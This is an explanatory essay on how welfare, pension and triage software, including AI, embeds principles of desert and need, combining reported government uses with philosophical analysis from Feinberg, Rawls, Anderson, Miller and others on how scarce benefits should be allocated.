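# How AI Systems Should Allocate Benefits When the Public Disagrees About Desert and Need

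## What AI does in welfare, pensions and triage, and where principles of justice enter

Governments and hospitals distribute goods that people often cannot secure for themselves, such as unemployment benefit, pensions, food aid, home care and donor organs. Two competing principles for deciding who should get them are desert and need. Under the principle of desert, a benefit goes to people who have a claim to it because of what they have done or are like, such as having worked and paid contributions for years. Under the principle of need, it goes to people who would otherwise suffer serious harm or be unable to live a minimally decent life in their society. Officials now apply both principles using software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), and the public still disagrees about which principle should come first.

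Take a woman of 26 with a two-year-old son. She has held one job, for four months, and she quit because she disliked it. She has no savings and cannot buy enough food. Her claim is strong on grounds of need. On grounds of desert it is weak, since her work record is short and her own choice brought about much of her hardship. (A man with a paid-off house and ample savings, whose employer dismisses him after thirty years, would get the opposite pair of answers.)

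In American law, her case falls under two programmes. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two tests that unemployment insurance generally applies: whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period, and whether she lost the job through no fault of her own. She would probably fail both. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which pays for food for people on low incomes, could still help her. Neither programme follows a single principle, since the earnings test also protects the insurance scheme's finances and SNAP has work requirements. But unemployment insurance depends more on desert and SNAP more on need, and any software that processes her two applications will reproduce that difference.

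### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed eligibility rules. *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes an example from Catalonia. A 2015 regional law requires energy companies to maintain a minimum supply to customers who cannot pay and who meet criteria such as low income. The software collects a household's data from several public databases, checks them against the criteria and fills in a report for the energy company. It does not learn from past cases, and the same inputs always produce the same result. The OECD still counts the software as AI because its definition covers any machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs.

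In Catalonia this software supports social workers. Elsewhere, simpler rule-based software makes the decision itself, so it often has more power over a claimant than more sophisticated software does. According to the OECD, Estonia, Norway and the Slovak Republic grant child benefit automatically when a baby is born, and Canada automatically grants some minimum pension benefits. Software can also end a benefit. For *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026) surveyed the officials who run Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. In 44 states, the computer system closes a case on or shortly after the renewal date if no renewal information has arrived.

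Predictive models instead learn from records of past cases to predict a target variable, a measurable outcome set by developers. For each new person, the model produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely that outcome is. Nevada bought such a system for SNAP. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, it attaches a risk score to each potential error, and caseworkers first check the cases most likely to contain a mistake. In Los Angeles, researchers and the local government use risk scores to identify people to help. They estimate which single adults already receiving social services are most likely to become homeless for the first time, and outreach workers contact those at highest risk.

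A ranking formula combines several facts about a person into one number and uses it to put people in order. Transplant services use such formulas to rank patients for donor organs. The designers usually set the weights in advance, whereas a predictive model derives its weights from data, though a formula can also include a risk score as an input. Outside medicine, Korea's workers' compensation agency calculates a vulnerability index for injured workers, uses it to identify those with the potential to be active again, and proposes a rehabilitation plan that its experts then discuss with the worker (OECD, 2025). A ranking is formally only a recommendation, but it determines who goes without when the organs or places run out partway down the list.

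Language models are the newest of these tools. They read documents that claimants upload, find the relevant policy passages for staff and answer questions from the public. Older image-recognition software can also do some of the document reading. New Mexico's Medicaid agency uses AI to check pay stubs, volunteers' timesheets and class schedules. Its chief information officer, Paula Morgan, said in Source New Mexico's *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI* that caseworkers make every eligibility decision. But a caseworker who relies on a misread pay stub will base the decision on the wrong income, and a claimant may never apply if a chatbot wrongly tells her that she does not qualify. Some agencies also want these tools to do more than read documents. Ho and colleagues quote a state agency's claim that its system had taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a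 huge backlog in a month.

### Where a principle of justice enters

Much of the work AI does in welfare, pensions and triage is clerical and favours neither desert nor need. Portugal, for example, uses face or voice recognition to confirm that retired civil servants abroad are still alive and can keep collecting their pensions. Distributive principles enter a system through decisions about who is eligible, who comes first, and whose claims officials check.

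Eligibility is the most visible of them. A legislature normally writes the eligibility rule, and programmers translate it into code. An income limit reflects need, and a minimum of past earnings at least partly reflects desert. Many programmes contain both kinds of rule. From January 2027, most adults who gained Medicaid through its expansion under the Affordable Care Act must show 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or study, unless they qualify for an exemption. Making a benefit depend on conduct is called conditionality. It brings desert into a programme for people on low incomes, although a legislator might support it simply as an incentive to work.

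When there is not enough for everyone at once, someone has to come first. The standard example is triage, which sorts cases by urgency. The OECD reports on research with British police data in which a machine-learning model predicted whether domestic violence would recur, so that police could respond fastest to the most dangerous calls. The model wrongly predicted no further violence in 6.3% of cases, compared with 11.5% for the traditional screening tool. This ordering follows need because it puts the gravest threat of harm first, regardless of what the caller has contributed to society. A housing office that moved applicants with long work records up its waiting list would be ranking by desert.

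Checking claims is an easily overlooked form of allocation, because it distributes burdens such as delay, requests for documents and suspicion. Evermore and Parker (2026), in *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*, found that staff must review flagged unemployment claims by hand, and several states told them that this delays legitimate claims when there are too few staff. Who bears these burdens depends largely on the target variable, which is the outcome the model is built to predict. A model that predicts overpayments directs caseworkers to people who may be receiving more than the rules allow. If the developers had chosen underpayments or wrongful refusals instead, the same caseworkers would be looking for people who had received less than they were entitled to.

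An agency may look for overpayments only to save money, or to keep funds for people in greater need, so we can't assume that this search reflects desert while the search for missed claimants reflects need. But a programme meant to meet need has at least as much reason to look for people it has missed as for people it has overpaid. The consequences of a flag also matter. The OECD suggests that people will tolerate more false alarms from a model that ranks emergency calls than from one that triggers severe action against a family.

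Because the three points are separate, one agency can follow desert at one of them and need at another. An employment office may pay unemployment insurance only to people with a sufficient work record, but use a profiling model to identify those at greatest risk of long-term unemployment and offer them training first. Neither the office nor its software is entirely "needs-based" or entirely "contributory".

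### How widely governments use these systems

The OECD's *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* (June 2024) examines the use of AI in benefits for people on low incomes, drawing on desk research, open-ended surveys and interviews. The uses include informing people about a benefit, testing eligibility against statutory criteria, finding undue payments and notifying people of the result. The OECD mainly hopes that AI will help more eligible people receive their benefits, and sooner. Its worries include systematically biased assessments of eligibility.

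The OECD's 2025 report cites a European observatory that had identified 58 uses of AI in social protection by national governments in the European Union as of May 2025, along with 40 at local and 17 at regional level. Most uses in OECD countries were in customer support, office automation and detecting error and fraud, while prediction was still fairly limited. Employment services have gone further, and about half of those in OECD countries use AI. In a 2024 OECD survey across 27 countries, only 40% of respondents thought that using AI to process and approve applications was good for users, and 25% disagreed.

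The best recent count for the United States is the Medicaid survey by Brooks and colleagues, conducted for the health research organisation KFF and Georgetown University, which covers 49 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2026, 22 states were using AI, 15 of them in eligibility and enrolment and 14 to assist consumers. Becker's *How Medicaid redeterminations reshaped states' policies* reported that an earlier KFF survey had found only five states using AI for eligibility and enrolment. That use has therefore roughly tripled. The tasks remain modest. Seven states use AI to help staff find policy information, five to extract data such as incomes from documents, and one to improve data matching. Thirteen have website chatbots. Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) told KFF that they were using AI to help carry out the new work requirements.

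Unemployment insurance relies more heavily on automated fraud detection. In early 2026, 34 of the 53 state and territorial agencies answered questions from Evermore and Parker. Automated fraud analytics were among the common tools, and many agencies said they now flag most suspected fraud before paying. The main threat they described was organised identity theft, which has little to do with whether genuine claimants deserve or need help, but false alarms delay genuine claims too.

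Michigan began using AI to review more SNAP cases early in 2026, as States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported in March. West Virginia has bought the same system as Nevada and expects to have it fully running by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. Still, Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) places most states at an early stage, with very few having built AI fully into their core operations. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all describe their systems as aids to caseworkers, but that doesn't show how often a busy caseworker overrules a flag, and public figures on this would be useful.

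### Accuracy, legality and justice

People arguing about these systems often conflate three questions. The first is whether the system is accurate, meaning that its outputs match the facts. The second is whether it applies the law, so that people receive their entitlements, the claims that an existing law or institutional rule grants them. The third is whether the principle in the law is just.

Accuracy alone cannot determine how benefits should be allocated, and it can be hard to assess. Michigan's SNAP system reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, but Blake reports that officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Without that figure, nobody can judge its accuracy. Headline percentages can also mislead. England is introducing a tool for home care visits that reportedly predicts patients' risk of falls with 97% accuracy.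 If only three patients in a hundred fell, a model that always predicted "no fall" would be just as accurate. Even a perfect prediction of falls would not settle whether the people most likely to fall should get priority for the available care.

Benefits systems can also fail by misapplying the law. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, describe Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid in 2025. The state denied her coverage because of an error in its benefits system, and she made progress only after months of pushback. People who prioritize desert and people who prioritize need can agree that this was wrong, because the law had already settled her claim. Software is not the only cause of problems with denials. Ho and colleagues report that agencies decided nearly half of their food aid denials in 2023 improperly or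 without adequate notice, which the researchers link to understaffed offices and outdated technology. A fair test of a new system therefore compares it with both the law's requirements and the performance of the staff it assists.

A benefits decision can follow the law perfectly and still raise the question of whether it is just. Fortune (2026) reported that SNAP enrolment fell by more than 13% in twelve months as stricter requirements took effect. Some of those who lost food aid no longer meet the rules. A correct computer and a careful caseworker would both refuse them, so anyone who objects has to object to the rules. Others, according to advocates, still qualify but missed a deadline or lacked a document. They are entitled to the benefit under the income rule, but a procedural rule may allow the state to withhold it, so a refusal can be lawful and still defeat the purpose of the programme.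 It is too early to know how large each group is.

The official SNAP error rate, 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, combines the three questions in a single number. It counts overpayments and underpayments but leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, which the government measures separately. Under the new federal law, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs. On the 2025 figures, that could apply to 35 states, which gives them good reason to buy software that lowers the rate. Yet a state could lower it while more eligible families went without food. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, makes a similar point, that a programme can be technically accurate and still fail to reach the people who need it. An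 agency that uses the official rate as its model's target variable also accepts the decision not to count eligible families who are wrongly turned away.

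## Desert: what it means to have earned a benefit

The claim that a retired nurse deserves her pension has several parts. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg separated them in 1970, and later writers on desert still start from his analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the basic form as "S deserves M in virtue of B". S is the person, M is the treatment, and B is the desert base, the fact about the person that grounds the claim. The nurse's desert base might be her forty years of nursing or the contributions she paid from her wages. Many claims also name a distributor who owes the treatment, in this case the state.

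People often leave the distributor out, and in benefit policy that hides a real question. A daughter who nurses her father for ten years deserves his thanks, and perhaps a larger share of his estate. It is less obvious that she deserves a pension credit from the state, because someone has to explain why a service to one man puts every taxpayer in her debt. (One answer is that the taxpayers would otherwise have paid for his care.)

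Desert also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* points out that a person may deserve something so slightly that other considerations easily override the claim. Not every fact about a person can be a desert base. It might be a fact about an innocent man that punishing him would have good consequences, but that doesn't make him deserve punishment. Similarly, stopping one claimant's benefit might deter others from cheating, but she doesn't deserve to lose it for that reason.

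### The pensioner with missing contributions

Desert differs from entitlement, which exists only where a law or institutional rule grants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a grandfather who leaves his whole fortune to a rich grandchild who treated him badly, and nothing to a poor one who was kind to him. The rich grandchild is entitled to the money, but the poor one deserves at least some of it.

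Pensions produce harder cases. Suppose a cleaner retires after thirty years of work in a country that requires twenty years of contributions for a pension. For twelve of those years, her employer deducted contributions from her wages but kept the money. The register shows only eighteen years of contributions, so the software rejects her claim.

A woman may be refused a pension because contributions deducted from her wages never reached the pension fund. If the law counts every contribution deducted from wages, she is entitled to the pension, and an official can correct the register. If the law counts only money that reached the fund, the refusal is legally correct, and someone would have to change the rule or find a discretionary power to pay her. She deserves the pension equally under both laws, because she did the work and gave up the wages.

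Suppose instead that the employer paid her in cash for those twelve years and nobody deducted anything. Her claim is as strong as before if work is the desert base, but weaker if the base is money paid in. The register shows eighteen years in all these cases, so software that reads only the register will treat them alike.

Philosophers almost universally reject the view that people deserve whatever the existing rules grant them, though an official might adopt it to avoid having to define desert. The view implies that under slavery, strong and healthy people deserve to work unpaid in the fields because the rules require it. If it were true, nobody could criticise a pension law for denying pensions to people who deserve them.

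### Four desert bases in benefit policy

Benefit rules commonly reward contributions paid, effort to find work, and service such as unpaid care. They also favour people who are not at fault for their need.

Contributions are the easiest basis for desert to count, but they depend on where a person started. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Michael Boylan in which one person finishes a puzzle that is already 80% complete, while another starts from nothing and completes 80%. People commonly credit the one who finished, who did a quarter as much. Contribution records can similarly favour people with a good education and a well-paid job, who build them up more easily. The value of a contribution also depends on luck in the labour market. Rawls (1999) observes in *A Theory of Justice* that it varies with the demand for a worker's skills and with how many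 other people offer them.

Rewarding effort to find work seems fairer to people who live where there are few jobs than rewarding results, but effort is harder to observe. If an agency counts applications, forty careless ones look better than five good ones. People also rarely deserve a benefit for effort towards a pointless goal, so a rule that makes claimants apply for jobs they cannot get tests obedience better than it tests desert.

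A record of paid work leaves out unpaid care. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, notes that people who look after children or sick relatives, almost all of them women, earn no market wage for it and often lack the time to earn a decent one elsewhere. Knight, in *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*, argues that refusing a job out of laziness is not equivalent to refusing one to look after an ageing relative, even though the conduct is the same.

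Lack of fault is an odd basis for desert because it is the absence of something. A man who loses his job when a factory closes has not earned anything by the closure. His lack of fault makes more sense as a condition for keeping a claim he already has. Unemployment insurance works this way, with separate tests for past earnings and fault.

The bases of desert can also conflict. Rawls agrees with John Stuart Mill that rewarding effort and rewarding contribution are contrary instructions, and that common sense provides no way to weigh them. A programmer therefore can't implement "give priority to the deserving" without first deciding how much weight each basis gets.

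### Responsibility without fault

Many philosophers accept a responsibility principle, which holds that a person can deserve something because of some fact about her only if she is responsible for that fact. The principle fits the hard-working student, who is responsible for her effort, and the criminal, who is responsible for his crime. It also explains why an innocent man doesn't deserve punishment just because punishing him would be useful, since he isn't responsible for its usefulness.

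Fred Feldman argues that people can deserve something without being responsible for what makes them deserve it. If a restaurant carelessly serves bad hamburgers, the customers who fall ill deserve an apology, a refund and some compensation, even though they are not responsible for being poisoned. Likewise, a child with a painful illness deserves her parents' care even though she did nothing to cause the illness.

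Defenders of the principle have two replies. The first is that justice may require compensating the customers even though, strictly speaking, they do not deserve it. The second, from Saul Smilansky, is that everyone deserves a certain baseline unless they are responsible for not deserving it. The poisoned customers have fallen below the baseline through no fault of their own, so they deserve help getting back to it. Smilansky's reply suits benefits better because it explains why a blameless person can have a claim before she has contributed anything.

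If the counterexamples succeed, however, the line between desert and need is less clear. If a sick child deserves care because she is sick, her claim rests on need. When a voter or a minister says that a family "deserves" help, we can't tell from the word alone which principle they have in mind.

### Penalties for predicted conduct

According to the temporality principle, a person cannot deserve something on a given base before she has that base. This is the usual objection to punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed.

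Some critics reject the principle that desert cannot depend on what a person will do in the future. A man who will commit a crime next year is already someone who will commit it, so perhaps there is already a basis for saying he deserves punishment. Some philosophers also think that rewards can rest on future performance, even if punishments cannot. A student might deserve a place at university partly because of what she will do with it. Others reply that a fact about the future is too dubious a basis for a claim that exists now.

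The temporality principle rules out a benefits agency cutting payments to claimants because a model predicts they will hide earnings next year. The cuts would be wrong even if the principle's critics were right about future crimes. If the model accurately gives a hundred claimants an 80% risk, about twenty of them will not hide earnings. Those twenty are not even future offenders, and the agency cannot identify them from the score.

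Many fraud models instead estimate whether a claim is already incorrect. The problem then is evidence rather than timing, because the claimant either has or has not misreported her income. The score may justify a closer look, but it does not show that she did anything wrong.

Feinberg's analysis suggests that a closer look at a claim doesn't have to be a penalty. He thought that people fundamentally deserve attitudes such as approval or disapproval, and that they deserve treatment such as a prize or a fine because it expresses those attitudes. An agency that checks one in fifty claims at random expresses no disapproval of anyone, so a claimant need not have done anything to deserve a check. She can still complain that the agency chooses unfairly which claims to check.

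The answer changes if the agency stops her payments while it investigates. A month without money for food does the same harm whether officials call it a sanction or a precaution. Officials can plausibly say that a suspension of a day or two is provisional and blames nobody. But an agency that suspends payments for longer, based only on a score, is imposing something close to a punishment on a person it merely suspects.

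### Smith, Jones and how to count desert

Anyone who wants software to weigh desert must also decide how to include it in the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates two methods with invented units of welfare, which measure how well a person's life goes. In its example, Smith deserves 10 units and Jones deserves 20.

One method values each person's welfare by multiplying what they get by what they deserve. Suppose Smith deserves 10 units and Jones deserves 20, both have nothing, and there are 10 units to give. Giving them to Smith produces a value of 10 × 10 = 100, and giving them to Jones produces 10 × 20 = 200. Jones therefore gets them, which seems reasonable because Jones is more deserving.

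But suppose Jones already has 100 units, five times what he deserves, and Smith still has none. The multiplier still favours Jones. The alternative is to measure fit by the distance between what people get and what they deserve, and to subtract that distance from their welfare. Jones's value is then 100 − 80 = 20, and Smith's is 0 − 10 = −10.

| Choice | Smith has | Jones has | Total with desert as a multiplier | Total with fit |
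|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | −10 + 20 = 10 |
| Give 10 to Smith | 10 | 100 | 100 + 2,000 = 2,100 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Give 10 to Jones | 0 | 110 | 0 + 2,200 = 2,200 | −10 + 20 = 10 |

The fit method implies that Smith should get the units, which is surely right. This is because each extra unit of welfare adds two to the total until a person reaches the level they deserve, and nothing after that.

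The ceiling doesn't solve every problem. In the original case, where both men have nothing, the fit method gives a total of −10 whoever receives the units, so Jones's greater desert no longer counts in his favour. The formula also gives equal and unequal shares the same total in some cases where equality seems clearly better. If two people each deserve 20 units and there are only 20 to share, the total is zero whether each gets 10 or one gets all 20. The philosopher Eric Carlson has proposed a more complicated formula under which equal shares are best when people are equally deserving.

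A benefits agency that multiplies the value of a payment by the applicant's years of work, with no ceiling, can end up sending money to a comfortable person with a long work record while someone with a short one goes hungry.

### Rawls's case against desert

John Rawls concedes that common sense tends to favour distribution according to moral desert, but he rejects desert as a principle of distributive justice. One of his arguments concerns luck.

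1. Nobody deserves their natural talents or the social position they start from.
2. A person's willingness to make an effort depends in good part on talent and upbringing.
3. There seems to be no way to discount for the good fortune that lies behind effort.
4. A system that rewards effort or achievement will therefore also reward undeserved luck.

Rawls concludes that the idea of rewarding desert is "impracticable". Scholars disagree about whether he leaves it any role at all.

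The premises about talent and upbringing are hard to deny, but they do not show that people deserve nothing. A runner can deserve a prize even if she did nothing to deserve her lungs. If people also had to deserve whatever makes them deserving, nobody could deserve anything, including blame. The political theorist David Miller's view, as Knight reports it, is less demanding: a person can deserve something for a performance if it is sufficiently within their control and the surrounding community values it. Someone who had a good upbringing can meet both conditions.

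The premise about discounting is stronger. Two claimants may both control how many jobs they apply for, but only one has a car, a quiet room and good health. An official who knows them both can make some allowance for this, but a national formula usually can't, so some defenders of desert confine it to small, local settings.

Rawls also rejects the view, which he attributes to his opponents, that justice is "happiness according to virtue". He argues that economic shares do not follow virtue and should not be designed to. A singer earns less when her voice deteriorates, but she has not become a worse person. He adds that moral worth cannot be the starting point for designing institutions, because it consists in wanting to act justly, which presupposes principles of justice. Organising society to reward moral worth would be like creating property in order to punish thieves. A government that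 tried to match happiness to virtue would also have to measure both.

Miller argues that philosophers make "a characteristic mistake" when they assume that deserving people must act from moral motives. A pension office, for example, needs to know whether a man paid his contributions, and it can ignore whether he was kind. Knight thinks Miller goes too far in separating desert from morality. Miller says that the mastermind of a bank robbery deserves more of the loot than the getaway driver, but Knight points out that a judge would treat the mastermind's larger role as a reason for a harsher sentence. Knight still accepts that people can deserve benefits for self-interested work that harms nobody.

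T. M. Scanlon argues that claims to deserve economic benefits are either mistaken or really claims about some other kind of justice. On his view, unequal benefits may be fair under a just scheme, but something other than desert has to justify the scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that citizens may deserve to live under such a scheme because they need it to flourish, though this bases desert mostly on need.

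Even if Rawls is right, people who have paid contributions keep a strong claim. He holds that people who meet the stated conditions of a just scheme are entitled to the benefits it led them to expect. But in his view, they cannot appeal to desert to show that the scheme should have been based on contributions.

### Luck egalitarianism and the uninsured driver

Some egalitarians tried to accept Rawls's point about luck while still holding people responsible for their choices. According to *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025), their central claim is that a disadvantage is unjust if the person who suffers it neither chose it nor was to blame for it. Unlike a desert theory, this view starts from equality, so nobody has to earn an equal share. Its supporters distinguish brute luck, such as being hit by a meteorite, from option luck, which is the result of a gamble the person could have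 declined, such as buying shares. Most want governments to compensate people only for losses from brute luck.

Option luck is not always easy to distinguish from brute luck. Suppose a man resigns a week before his employer goes bankrupt and dismisses everyone. His unemployment is his own doing if option luck depends on choice, but not if it depends on control, since he would have lost the job anyway.

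Anderson, who coined the term "luck egalitarianism", argues that the view abandons the imprudent. In her example, an uninsured driver causes a crash by making a careless illegal turn, and the ambulance crew leaves him to die by the road when they learn he was at fault. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which she attributes to Eric Rakowski, this is just. A post office would also have to admit the guide dogs of people born blind, but could turn away those of people blinded by their own bad driving. Carers would fare badly because their poverty would count as chosen. She adds that a state applying the view would have to make intrusive judgements about how far people were responsible for their misfortunes.

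A luck egalitarian can accept these results, require public insurance, or add a second value, such as desert, that limits what people lose by their choices. Brouwer and Kloeg imagine Agnes, who chooses to rescue her neighbour from a burning house and gets hurt. If people should bear only the consequences they deserve, she probably shouldn't pay her own medical bills, and a similar argument would protect carers. Knight also uses desert to protect the careless driver. The driver may deserve blame and a fine, but being a person gives him some positive desert, and one careless act isn't enough to cancel his claim to treatment.

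Anderson accepts the spirit of the claim that even negligent drivers do not deserve to die for lack of care. But she thinks it supports having society guarantee certain goods to everyone, rather than luck egalitarianism. A careless driver whose son dies in the crash may suffer far more from his death than from an untreated leg injury. In Anderson's view, society still owes the driver leg surgery but not compensation for her grief.

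Under this reply, the driver would be saved, but only because he is guaranteed a minimum that does not depend on how responsibly he behaved. Choice can still matter above that minimum. The 26-year-old woman who quit a job she disliked would get food, but the state could refuse her unemployment insurance. Anderson does not oppose every condition. She criticises an unconditional basic income, arguing that the payment could be much higher if able-bodied people had to do socially useful work.

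### Can administrative data show desert?

All of these theories require information about people's lives, but a benefits system has mostly records. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a society cannot distribute goods by merit, because people know too little about one another's merit and too readily overrate their own. In *Desert and merit*, Miller (1998) similarly asks how anyone can know what people deserve without seeing inside their heads. Applied to benefits software, the argument has four premises.

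1. To allocate by desert, a system must establish facts such as effort, service and fault.
2. Administrative data record events, such as payments, job applications and dismissals, and leave those facts out.
3. Nobody can reliably infer the missing facts from the recorded events.
4. A system should not allocate by a principle if it cannot establish the facts on which that principle depends.

It would follow that software running on administrative data should not allocate by desert.

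The premise about which facts matter depends on the desert base, meaning whatever is supposed to make someone deserve the benefit. If the base is contributions paid, effort and motive are irrelevant, and a payment record is direct evidence of it. The argument is therefore weak against an ordinary contributory pension, provided that someone can correct the register when it is wrong, as it was in the cleaner's case.

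The data mostly leave out effort, service and fault, though agencies could collect more. Carers can register the care they provide, for example, but a blank field may mean either that someone provided no care or that nobody asked. These gaps are unlikely to be random, because informal workers and family carers do much of their work where no employer or agency records it. A model trained on these records could learn to treat people who have served others for years as if they had done nothing.

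The missing facts are hardest to infer when they concern motive. "Refused job offer" looks the same in a database whether a man is lazy or looking after his mother. An interview could distinguish the two cases, and courts routinely judge intent from incomplete evidence. So the premise holds for records alone but not for every procedure an agency could use. But fuller inquiries take time and intrude on people's private lives. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff has warned that claimants may have to make "shameful revelations", such as proving that they cannot find work when others easily can. Software that inferred the same things from bank and phone records would spare claimants the interview but monitor them more closely.

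The last premise is too strong. Records of need are also incomplete, since they may miss cash earnings, debts or help from relatives, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore need. A more defensible version would require more evidence when a mistake would do the claimant more harm. Crediting someone with a year of care on thin evidence costs the public a little money. Cutting off her food because a database suggests that she is idle could seriously harm her, so an agency should first ask her why she turned the job down.

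## Need: what it is and how to distribute by it when there is too little

A benefit office that stopped measuring desert and looked only at need would still have to decide which requests are for needs, and whose needs to meet when money runs short. Suppose three people apply for emergency grants in winter, all saying they need the money. One is addicted to heroin, one has a broken boiler, and one cannot pay for an internet connection.

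### Needs and wants

Brian Barry argued in 1965 that people always need a thing for some further end, so only the end matters morally. An arsonist needs a match, for example, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. David Wiggins replied that "need" also has a sense in which the end is already fixed, because people need whatever they must have to avoid harm. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that the word has two senses. He compares it with "must", which means that some standard requires a thing, where the standard depends on context. A benefit office doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on any of these views it has to specify what harm it is trying to prevent.

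Harry Frankfurt separates needs from mere desires by what a person can control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he holds that going without something harms a person only if she cannot get rid of her desire for it, as in an addiction, or if she needs it regardless of what she desires, as a sick person needs medicine. On this account, the heroin user has a need with moral force if he cannot get rid of his desire. The office still doesn't have to buy him heroin, because treatment may prevent the same harm. Researchers disagree about whether people with addictions can get rid of the desire. Heyman (2017) reports that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years, and that heroin addicts can voluntarily regulate their cravings. The office can infer little about a particular applicant from that average.

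Wiggins calls a need vital if leaving it unmet would cause grave harm, the need is hard to change, and almost nothing else would do instead. He treats urgency, or how soon the harm will come, separately. An elderly applicant's need for warmth in January is vital, but her need for that particular boiler may not be, since an electric heater would keep her warm this week and the office could pay for the repair later.

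Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds a flaw in Wiggins's test, which counts a thing as needed only if there is no realistic way to avoid harm without it. A traveller stranded in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt, seems to need a fire and also to need warm clothes. But either would save her, so the test implies that she needs neither, only something that will keep her safe. An office that applied the test literally could refuse the boiler repair because a heater would do, and then refuse the heater because a repair would do. The usual remedy is to distinguish needs from their satisfiers. Warmth is the need, the boiler and the heater are satisfiers, and the office should provide at least one of them.

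The internet connection is easiest to justify on David Miller's account. He follows Wiggins in defining needs by harm, but he thinks a person also suffers harm if she cannot live a minimally decent life in her own society. Food is therefore a basic need everywhere, while literacy is a societal need in any technologically advanced country. An internet connection plausibly becomes a societal need once employers advertise only online. (An agency that closes its counters and takes claims through a website helps to create the need it may later refuse to meet.)

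These accounts also leave open how badly off someone has to be to count as in need. Miller draws the line at a minimally decent life, whereas Colton thinks that in ordinary speech people need whatever brings them closer to a life that is going well. Fletcher imagines Felipe, who is flourishing when he contracts an illness that would cause him long periods of pain but leave him above any minimal threshold. Felipe surely needs the transplant that would cure him. Fletcher finds it more plausible to define need by harm of any size, so that a person with a headache needs painkillers. That fits how people talk, but it would count nearly every applicant as in need, and the office would have to choose among them entirely by ranking them.

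### Sharing 600 kilocalories

"To each according to their needs" is a clear instruction when there is enough for everyone. When there isn't, it does not say who should go short. The encyclopedia gives the example of two people without enough to eat. Call them Ines, who is 1,000 kilocalories a day short of a healthy diet, and Omar, who is 500 short. There are 600 kilocalories to share. If their bodies use food equally well, six possible rules give these results:

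| Rule | Ines gets | Omar gets | Gaps left (Ines, Omar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in proportion to the gaps | 400 | 200 | 600, 300 |
| Make the remaining gaps equal | 550 | 50 | 450, 450 |
| Help the worst off until others are level | 550 | 50 | 450, 450 |
| Make the total gap as small as possible | 100 to 600 | 0 to 500 | 900 in total |
| Count Ines's gains double | 600 | 0 | 400, 500 |
| Close as many gaps completely as possible | 100 | 500 | 900, 0 |

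Proportional shares still leave Ines twice as hungry as Omar. The rule suits desert better than need. If Ines had done twice as much work as Omar, a reward twice as large would match what she had done. But food is meant to relieve hunger, so it matters how hungry each person remains.

Equalizing people's remaining unmet need solves this problem, but the rule can recommend making people worse off. *Meeting Need* (Hassoun, 2009) tests a formula Miller proposed in 1999, which adds everyone's unmet need to the differences in unmet need between every pair of people and aims for the lowest total. Suppose one person lacks two units of food, five people lack one, and a seventh has enough. Unmet need is 7 and inequality is 12, for a score of 19. If an official takes food away until all seven lack two units, inequality falls to 0 and the score improves to 14.

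Hassoun also shows that adding people who receive nothing can change the formula's result. Suppose the office can give one unit to the hungriest person or one unit to each of the five who lack one. The formula favours the hungriest person, by 12 points to 14. Add four well-fed people to the group, and it favours the five, by 22 to 36. An office using this formula could therefore change who gets food by changing whom it includes in its database. Uppsala University's *Measuring need, not ranking suffering* (2025) reports that the medical ethicist Niklas Juth and his co-authors make a similar argument about severity, which the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom use to set priorities in health care. If severity were comparative, one patient's illness would become more or less severe whenever other people's health changed.

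Strict priority for the worst off gives the same 550 and 50 here, and it never takes food from anyone. It works badly when the worst-off person can hardly benefit. If Ines absorbed only a tenth of what she ate, the rule would give her all 600 kilocalories and Omar none, even though that would close her gap by only 60.

Minimising total unmet need has the opposite weakness. If Ines and Omar absorb food equally well, most splits reduce the total gap from 1,500 to 900, so the rule does not choose between them. But if Ines absorbed 80% of her food and Omar all of his, the rule would require feeding Omar fully and leaving Ines 920 short. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, takes the rule seriously because it is plausible that unmet need is an injustice when resources exist to meet it, and that injustice should be minimised. He rejects it because it ignores how people fare compared with one another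 and may do nothing for those in greatest need.

Roger Crisp's weighted priority principle is a compromise. It multiplies each reduction in a person's need by a weight based on how needy the person was at the start. Ines's gap is twice Omar's, so her gains count double. If the weights stay fixed, she gets all the food and ends up less hungry than he is. An office can avoid this by recalculating the weights as the gaps close, which again gives Ines 550 and Omar 50. Unlike strict priority, the principle takes account of who can benefit, and it would feed Omar first if Ines absorbed less than half of her food. *Competing principles for allocating health care resources* describes similar efforts in Dutch and British government circles to give more weight to health gains for the worst off.

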